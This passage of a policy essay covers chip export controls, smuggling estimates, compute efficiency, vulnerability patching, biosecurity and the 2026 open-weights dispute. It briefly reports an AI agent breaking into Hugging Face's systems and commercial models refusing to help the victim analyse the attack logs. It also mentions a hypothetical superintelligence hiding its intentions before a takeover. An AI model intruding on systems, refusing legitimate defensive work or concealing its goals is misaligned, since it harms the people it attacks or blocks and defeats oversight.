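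A reversal can also leave a gap. The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have covered chips and the weights of some closed models. Two days before the rule was to take effect, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may then have bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later BIS said in guidance that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023, so exporters had apparently spent that year unsure about a rule that was already in force.

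The H200 decision is the hardest to reconcile with a policy based on danger. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government. If a chip is too dangerous to sell, a fee doesn't make it safer. Officials could reply that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers.

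BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. China could receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers had. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that this would allow up to 850,000 H200s, while IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the limit at about a million chips. The presumption of refusal still applied to Chinese companies that wanted H200s in Malaysia, so they had a better chance of importing the chips into China than of using them abroad.

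The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Lutnick thought chips sent there were unusually likely to end up elsewhere.

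Politics had a lot to do with the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to someone at Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. ChinaTechNews (2026) reported in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* that American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In an unusual announcement for a regulator, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

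Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards tighter controls, with interruptions. Even a short interruption has lasting effects, because a seller can't recall a chip. The H20s that China bought before April 2025 still work, whereas Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours of Lutnick's letter.

The advantage of relying on one government is that it can act faster than any treaty could. Within weeks of the November rule, Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put loans for related data centres on hold (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

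### How many chips got through

Nobody knows how much compute China has. ChinaTalk added up every source it could find in the spring of 2026 and expressed the result in H100 equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
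| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's AI compute. This is well above the 5% ownership share given earlier, partly because it includes rented chips. A colleague at ChinaTalk got nearly the same number by working backwards from the compute China's models need, but the publication was confident only in the order of magnitude.

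Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling, using evidence from both ends of the trade. On the export side, Epoch collected public allegations of missing chips, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for almost 90% of that total, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Epoch then had to guess what fraction of smuggling becomes public. If the allegations covered 80% of it, the total would be about 375,000 H100 equivalents, but if they covered 10%, it would be 3 million.

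On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of black-market sellers by how much each might sell. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the CNAS method, so the fairly close agreement among the three estimates is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

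Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Two countries' trade figures never match exactly, and these include ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis used the Indonesian and Malaysian records to calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for an ordinary server.

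They believe that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. That is enough power for 1.2 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the figure for the Amazon cluster described earlier, and newer chips do more with the same electricity. The 1.2 million figure is near the top of Epoch's range, although it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The top of that range is roughly what American cloud companies have left after serving American laboratories. Until November 2026, this kind of rental was mostly legal.

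In ChinaTalk's central estimates, smuggling supplied about 16% of China's compute, while over half came from chips that American rules allowed Chinese companies to buy or rent. This is encouraging for supporters of chip controls, because a government can close gaps in its own rules more easily than it can catch smugglers. Nanos and colleagues point to a gap, still open in December 2026, that lets Chinese companies legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

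Both foreign routes may now be narrowing. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million.

China's own factories can't yet replace these supplies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed very generously that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Measured by total computing power, Huawei's output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia.

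The controls on chipmaking equipment have held up better than the controls on chips. A smuggler can hide a few hundred chips in a shipment of ordinary servers, and a customer can rent chips over the internet. Neither method works for an EUV machine, which fills a room and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is stuck with older technology because it can't get the best machines.

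### How far behind are Chinese models?

On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. But when CAISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind.

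Stanford's AI Index gave a different impression, with a gap of just 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). These results can all be right. If the leading score rises by 1% a month, a 2.7% gap is nearly three months, but if it rises by 0.3% a month, the same gap is nine months. New models also appear at irregular intervals, so the estimated lag depends on whether one compares a model with the next one above it, the next one below it or a smooth curve, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* All of these comparisons use public models, so the real gap is longer if American laboratories are holding back stronger ones.

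It is harder to say how much of the lag the controls caused. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and Huawei was already designing AI chips, so some domestic production would exist anyway. But without the controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought many more Nvidia chips. They paid smugglers up to twice the normal price and rented around a million H100 equivalents abroad, which suggests a lot of unmet demand.

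A rough model shows how much the missing chips might matter. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Researchers also find ways to do more with the same compute, worth perhaps another factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplied together, these make the leader's effective compute grow about sevenfold annually. If one side has R times as much compute as the other and both grow at the same rate g, the follower is behind by:

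lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

By ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China, which implies that China lags by 11 months. The observed lag is somewhat shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers learn from published research and American models, and because American companies split their compute among several laboratories and many customers.

If the United States had stopped all smuggling and all foreign rental, the lag would have risen to about 16 months. If China instead received the million chips that the H200 decision might allow, the lag would fall to about nine months. The model leaves out too much for these exact numbers to be reliable. But its results suggest that even perfect enforcement would have gained the United States months rather than decades, because the field moves so quickly that a large advantage in chips gives only a modest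 lead in time.

### Doing the same with less

The advantage in time also shrinks if the question is when a rival will reach a particular ability, instead of how far behind the leader it is. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. After t months, a model that once took C operations to train would need:

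C × 2^(−t/8)

If the computation needed to match a given model halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. A developer could then match a model that took 10^26 operations, the threshold in several laws and bills, with about 1.6 × 10^24. If the original took 195 days on 20,000 chips, about 310 of the same chips could match it in the same time, and they would fit in a large room. The halving time is uncertain. If it is 14 months, the developer would need about 9 × 10^24 operations after four years, and if it is five months, about 1.3 × 10^23.

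DeepSeek V3 fits the trend well. Training a model takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or piece of text, that it trains on. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth of what outsiders think GPT-4 used. V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on most tests. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves three times every two years, it should fall to about a sixth in 21 months.

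The rate of progress may have risen since 2023, because AI now does much of the research at leading laboratories. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the measured progress appears only in very large models, so developers with less computing power may have gained much less than average.

Buterin's warning about laptops looks too pessimistic, at least for training. Five years from now, training a model to match one that takes 10^26 operations today would still take a single H100 about 59 years, and laptops are much slower. Running a finished model takes far less computation.

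### Spending more on use

Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so developers can improve performance by using more compute when the model runs. A law based only on training compute would treat a model the same way whether it reasoned for a second or for a day.

The same shift made the export rules less effective, as the H20 shows. Officials had focused on arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. But to generate each token for a single user, a chip has to read all of the model's active weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, can read them 57 times a second. An H100 is several times faster at arithmetic, but it reads only 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough to read the weights 48 times. Companies usually serve many users at once, which makes arithmetic matter more, but the H20 was still an excellent chip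 for running models. The January 2026 rule also limits memory speed.

In another way, this change makes chips more useful as a chokepoint. A stolen model on a small computer can help one hacker, but running a million copies or having the model do research around the clock takes many chips. Chip controls limit how much work a country can get out of its models, even when they can no longer stop the country from having them.

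### Training in several places at once

Chips in a training run normally share their results after every step. This requires very fast connections, which is the main reason developers put the chips in one place. Suppose two sites are training a model with 72 billion parameters. An update for every parameter is about 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. If each step takes ten seconds to compute, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

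In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its updates. With 500 steps between updates, the 19-minute delay comes after every 83 minutes of training, and compression can make it much shorter. In the researchers' own small experiments, DiLoCo worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

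Companies have since used such methods over the internet. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on up to 112 H100s across three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained in early 2026, used about eight times as many, or 4.8 × 10^23. That is still only about a two-hundredth of 10^26, which the largest laboratories had already passed by then.

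Small groups are therefore far from the frontier. A government with tens of thousands of hidden chips is a bigger worry, since it could spread them across many ordinary-looking buildings that wouldn't stand out in satellite photographs. It would still have to get the chips from somewhere, so sales records would remain useful even when photographs no longer were. BIS's rule about linked data centres is meant to cover this kind of splitting, but it only works if the operators admit that the buildings are linked.

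### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. This can save a great deal of compute because the other model's developer has already worked out what a good answer looks like. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several existing open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics contest. A similar model that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, using much more compute, solved 47%.

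A company can do this to a competitor too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, the collection would be about a thousandth of the text that V3 trained on, and enforcing chip export rules would not reveal it.

Distillation has limits. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that weak models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but learned few new facts or skills. Distillation seems to work much better when the student model is already strong, and training a strong student takes compute. A developer also can't use distillation to overtake the model it is copying. So distillation may explain why Chinese models stay close behind American ones, but this source of progress would end if American laboratories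 stopped releasing better models.

### What a temporary lever is good for

Each of these trends makes it cheaper to match the abilities of older models. They help much less with building the world's most capable model, because the leader can use the same efficient methods on more chips. Limits on the largest clusters can therefore still slow the development of the first superintelligence, even after they no longer keep older but dangerous abilities out of reach.

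A delay of a year or two may also be enough. At the eight-month rate, better methods would take about 27 months to make up for a 90% cut in compute and 53 months for a 99% cut. Buterin's soft pause of one to two years would end before then. The cut would probably also slow research, because testing new methods takes compute.

Plan A needs chip controls to hold for far longer. If the trend continued until 2040, a single H100 could reproduce the result of a 10^26-operation training run in under a week. The trend almost certainly won't continue for that long, but an agreement meant to last until 2040 would clearly have to restrain research into better methods, which is much harder than counting chips.

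Governments can update thresholds, but so far they have been slow to do so. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and another 18 months to restrict the H20. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could only raise the 10^26 threshold, although efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Lowering it to 1.6 × 10^24 operations, however, would apply the rule to anyone with a few hundred good chips, including many universities and small companies. That would make it hard to keep Sastry and colleagues' promise to leave small-scale computing alone.

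Permanently denying China advanced AI looks unrealistic. After four years of controls, its best models are less than a year behind, and its own manufacturers now supply more of its compute than smugglers or legal imports do. The more the controls succeed, the more reason China has to build an industry that no American official can influence. The delay is worth that drawback only if somebody uses the time well.

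Governments can still use chips to work out who is able to train a frontier model, though they have done surprisingly little of this. Plan A expects investigators to find 98.5% of the world's chips, which means missing only 1.5%. Epoch's central estimate is that about 3% of the world total has been smuggled, and even the low end of its range is about 1.5%. Chinese help and chips that can prove their location would make the search easier, but part of the problem is that nobody has had to keep records. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese customers, and none of them would say. Congress could require them to answer without blocking any chip purchases.

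## Can open models and distributed defence replace gatekeepers?

Most people who defend chip controls want someone to use the time the controls provide to build defences. Supporters of distributed defence doubt that the controls are necessary. They would let powerful models spread and work on making the world harder to harm. Software companies would fix flaws before criminals found them, buildings would clean their air, and DNA suppliers would check their orders. These measures work against any attacker, whichever model they use, and don't require anyone to decide who should have access to a model.

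### When better tools help the defender

The proposal depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attack or defence cheaper. If ten cents spent on defence can cancel out a dollar spent on attack, a society can let almost anyone have the technology. If cancelling out that dollar takes a hundred dollars of defence, each new user makes everyone else less safe, and people will eventually ask for a gatekeeper.

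The balance can shift as both sides improve. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that more investment may help attackers at first and defenders later. Software is a good example. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that he finds and the defender misses:

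100 × p × (1 − p)

This comes to 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and 1 when it is 99%. So if both sides get better AI, the world becomes more dangerous for a while and then much safer. That is the hopeful theory behind open models, and it holds only if defenders have tools as good as the attackers'.

It also assumes that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a fraction f, the attacker can use:

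100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance of finding a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

In this model, better tools help only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. The 12% figure comes from the best public data on AI-found flaws.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

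Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629. Outside security firms checked about 6,400 of the possible flaws and judged 94% of those to be real.

The bottleneck is the human work of checking, reporting and repairing flaws. In May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. From then until November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even with no new reports.

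The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Many reports are recent, Anthropic's count misses some repairs, and some flaws hardly matter. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. He also found that Anthropic's headline number of repairs was about twice the number in its own detailed ledger. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Withholding them keeps criminals from learning about unrepaired flaws, but it means outsiders must rely on a gatekeeper even to learn how well the defence is going.

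Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers repaired over 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Anthropic thought this was mainly because much open-source software depends on volunteers. So money could speed up the slowest part of this defence.

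A fix also protects nobody until people install it. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's data on breaches end in October 2025, months before Mythos, so defenders were already fixing fewer flaws, and more slowly, before the surge in AI-found flaws.

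### What happens when everyone patches at once

The obvious remedy, installing patches faster, has its own dangers. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive told the newspaper that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

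That month a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's classified internal network was unreliable for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed repairs to PHP, a programming language, after which some systems did "not come back up" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Officials said the agency's intelligence work continued and that they saw no sign of an attack.

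By Clayton's account, the NSA is a clear case of a defence causing the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. It is weaker evidence about AI because, as Matishak noted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026), nobody has said publicly whether a person or a model found the PHP flaws. It also doesn't explain the other failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw no indication that they were connected.

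Defenders could avoid much of this strain if they knew which flaws to fix first. Of about 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%. An organisation that could identify those in advance could test its patches properly and leave most of the rest for later. But that share is low partly because attacks used to take a lot of work, and AI reduces that work.

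### Who pays for a defence that everyone shares?

A company has a reason to protect its own product. Nobody has much reason to pay for a small piece of free software that ten thousand companies use, since each of them would rather somebody else did. Buterin has spent years on this problem, and one of his answers is quadratic funding. Many people give small amounts to a project, and a central pool tops up the total to:

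(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and the pool adds nothing. The formula rewards projects that many people value, and no committee has to choose among them.

Buterin concedes that quadratic funding easily becomes a popularity contest. The money goes to apps that people see every day and not to the obscure software underneath them, which is a serious fault if that software contains the unrepaired flaws. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer narrow questions about which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other projects, and the models that agree best with the jurors get the most weight. Both schemes still need someone to provide the money, and neither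 can make a government or a rich company do so.

### Can AI turn a novice into a virologist?

In biology, the balance depends partly on how much a model helps people who couldn't otherwise make a pathogen. Written and computer-based tests suggest it helps a great deal. According to a researcher writing for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it and beat trained experts on several tests.

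Results have been different for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt the main steps of building a virus, using harmless materials. Half could search the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

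The trial had only nine successes, too few to measure the effect precisely. Its result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6 times. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* stresses that the AI group did better at nearly every individual step. Among participants who completed the trial, 80% of the AI group grew cells, compared with 63% of the others. The models are also more than a year old. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests that a likely reason for the modest results is that beginners often lack practical skill more than knowledge.

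If hands-on lab skill is the bottleneck, trained biologists are the people to worry about. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let an expert try far more designs than before. There are fewer malicious experts than malicious novices, but a trial on novices provides almost no evidence about experts.

### Defending against a disease

Someone who knows how to build a virus still needs the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and they can update their screening software as quickly as any other program. But a buyer needs only one careless supplier. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and that 36 had sent them.

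AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything on the list. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested this on screening software and then worked with its makers to improve it. The improved programs caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. It is encouraging that defenders moved first, but the improvement helps only where suppliers use the software. Screening costs money, so companies that do it are at a disadvantage until a law requires it of everyone. The American framework of 2024 covered only federally funded buyers.

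DNA screening is also gatekeeping, since a supplier decides who may buy what. Many people who reject licences for AI models support it anyway, because it covers a narrow and plainly dangerous product and doesn't restrict general knowledge. They are proposing to move control closer to the harm, which is a good idea but still relies on a gatekeeper.

If someone does release a virus, clean air protects people even before anyone has identified it. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the flow of clean air. If ventilation changes the air once an hour and a portable filter adds the equivalent of four more changes, the concentration falls to a fifth. Suppose each case would otherwise infect three people, and half of those infections would happen in rooms that now have such filters. Each case would then infect 1.8 people. The epidemic would grow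 much more slowly, but people would still need masks, tests or a vaccine to end it.

Equipping every American commercial building with air cleaners would cost only about $65 billion, or roughly 0.2% of a year's American GDP. This assumes that a $200 machine can clean the air for 300 square feet, and that these buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor, as a 2018 government survey found. But somebody would have to make and install over 300 million machines and then keep changing the filters, and no country has done anything on this scale. A building's owner would also pay for this while the benefit went mostly to visitors, and the main American standard for controlling airborne infection, published in 2023, is voluntary.

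Earlier detection would make every other measure more effective. If cases double every three days, noticing an outbreak two weeks sooner means facing about a 25th as many infections. Ordinary waste-water tests detect viruses that scientists already know. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can also reveal an unfamiliar one, though it costs more because most of that material is harmless. Public health agencies would have to fund this testing every year, including the many years when it found nothing.

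### Lies, fraud and persuasion

Defences against false information are faster to install, since most of them are software. Buterin's favourite is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win every time, so the system predicts how a user will rate a note with a formula:

rating = average + user's generosity + note's quality + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

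The computer works out these numbers from past ratings. If one camp rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the viewpoint term explains the ratings and the quality score stays low. X normally shows the note only if its quality score reaches about 0.4, which requires approval from people who usually disagree. X publishes the code and data, so outsiders can check the result, but X could still shut the system down.

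Community Notes on X work but often appear late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a post got about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared on it, but only about 12% fewer over its whole life, because most people share a post soon after it goes up.

AI can help people deceive others or defend against deception. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion by 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Fraud may be easier to stop, because banks lose money from it and can pay for protection. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer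 that a criminal tried to arrange with a hacked email account and fake phone calls.

### The letter of July 2026

The dispute over open weights became a public fight in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter mentioned earlier. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI.

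The signatories argued that outsiders can't tell when a closed model has failed, and that depending on a few such models creates "single points of failure". They admitted that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as capable.

A break-in the week before gave them a good example. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how an AI agent entered the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters refused because the material looked like an attack. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days.

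The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model, as the computer scientist Yoav Artzi pointed out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026). Artzi added that Hugging Face at least had a company to hold responsible. A closed model did the damage, other closed models refused to help the victim, and an open model helped instead. The closed companies could partly fix this by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic's verification programme does, but that wouldn't help a small company that hadn't applied before an attack. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

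Companies that run their own copies of an open model are safe from a shutdown order, but they all share the model's flaws. The developer of GLM-5.2, for example, has no way to update every copy.

### Did Anthropic ask for a ban?

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless, because the restriction would rarely apply to terrorists and hackers. He agreed with the signatories that open models help competition and give customers more control.

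He disagreed about who benefits from wide access to dangerous abilities, and his main example was biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing a defence would take years even with an effort like the American government's Covid vaccine programme. The laboratory trial supports his argument less than the written tests do, but he is right that defences would be slow. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

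The same test would affect closed and open models very differently. A closed model that can write dangerous code can still be sold with safeguards, as Fable 5 was. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so it would pass only if it lacked the ability altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A strict test could therefore amount to a ban on the strongest open models, though Anthropic hasn't asked for one.

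Developers may be able to remove some abilities before release. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) deleted texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and its other abilities were largely unaffected, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. This approach seems promising for biology but would be much harder for hacking, because finding flaws to repair takes the same skill as finding flaws to exploit.

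Everyone in this dispute had something to gain. Artzi, who works at both Google DeepMind and Cornell, noted that open models threaten the enormous valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia profits if many developers train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs the website where people share open models, which academics such as Artzi need for research. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded an open-model company in China, said the companies that hadn't signed were more interesting than those that had, according to The Next Web. Amodei said protecting his business had never been the aim. Since each side's beliefs match its interests, the evidence on attack and defence is a better guide than anyone's motives.

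### Waiting for the first small disaster

Scott Alexander stayed neutral on open-weight models. He thinks they could determine whether ordinary people own their AI or live as "corporate serfs", but he doubts that they will last. He argues that people hate preparing for disasters and love reacting to them, so if criminals use open models to steal billions of dollars, governments will panic and ban the models. He therefore thinks safety advocates needn't use their influence to push for a ban now.

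He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that wants to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready, and there might be no small disaster first. He expects open models to stay about six months behind closed ones, so if the leading closed models are well aligned, they can help people prepare for a dangerous open one.

Alexander thinks bioterrorism would give a warning too, because most attempts fail and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare that none might happen in between. If attempts occur randomly, averaging r per year, and the dangerous transition takes T years, the chance of none is e^(−rT). For a one-year transition, that is about 61% with one attempt every two years and about 2% with four attempts a year. His argument therefore depends on AI making attempts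 more frequent, which he expects but can't be sure of.

If a model with released weights causes trouble, a government can treat that as a warning and stop the next model, but it can't stop the one already released. Alexander's approach therefore works only if the model that makes attackers twice as effective comes out well before the one that makes them a thousand times as effective.

### The case for resilience

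Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) partly in response to the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that elites once kept education and political power to themselves because they didn't trust ordinary people with them, and that the Enlightenment succeeded by spreading both. He feared that licensing would reverse this by giving officials and a few companies the full models and everyone else restricted versions. He thought this unequal access would give those officials and companies enormous power. He preferred regulating harmful uses to regulating who may develop a model.

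The history of literacy is a good reason to distrust people who call the public unready. It is a weaker guide to a technology that might let one person kill thousands, because learning to read didn't give peasants that ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more practical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools even when the tools improve quickly. They recommend policies for resilience, which limit harm and help society recover whatever happens. As in their essay against licensing, they want defences placed close to where the harm would occur. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see who is sending it and to how many people.

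However, if hospitals take years to adopt useful AI, they will also take years to adopt better security, as the 43-day median for urgent patches suggests. Criminals can adopt AI faster because there are few of them and they don't have to go through a procurement department.

People who support gates have also written about adaptation. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, who helped write the main papers on compute controls and licensing, also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024). The paper divides adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. With AI-written scams, for instance, a government could punish scammers, a bank could delay suspicious payments, and an insurer could repay victims. The co-authors thought controls on developers would become less practical as more people became able to build a given model, so society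 would eventually need to adapt in any case.

### One gap is enough

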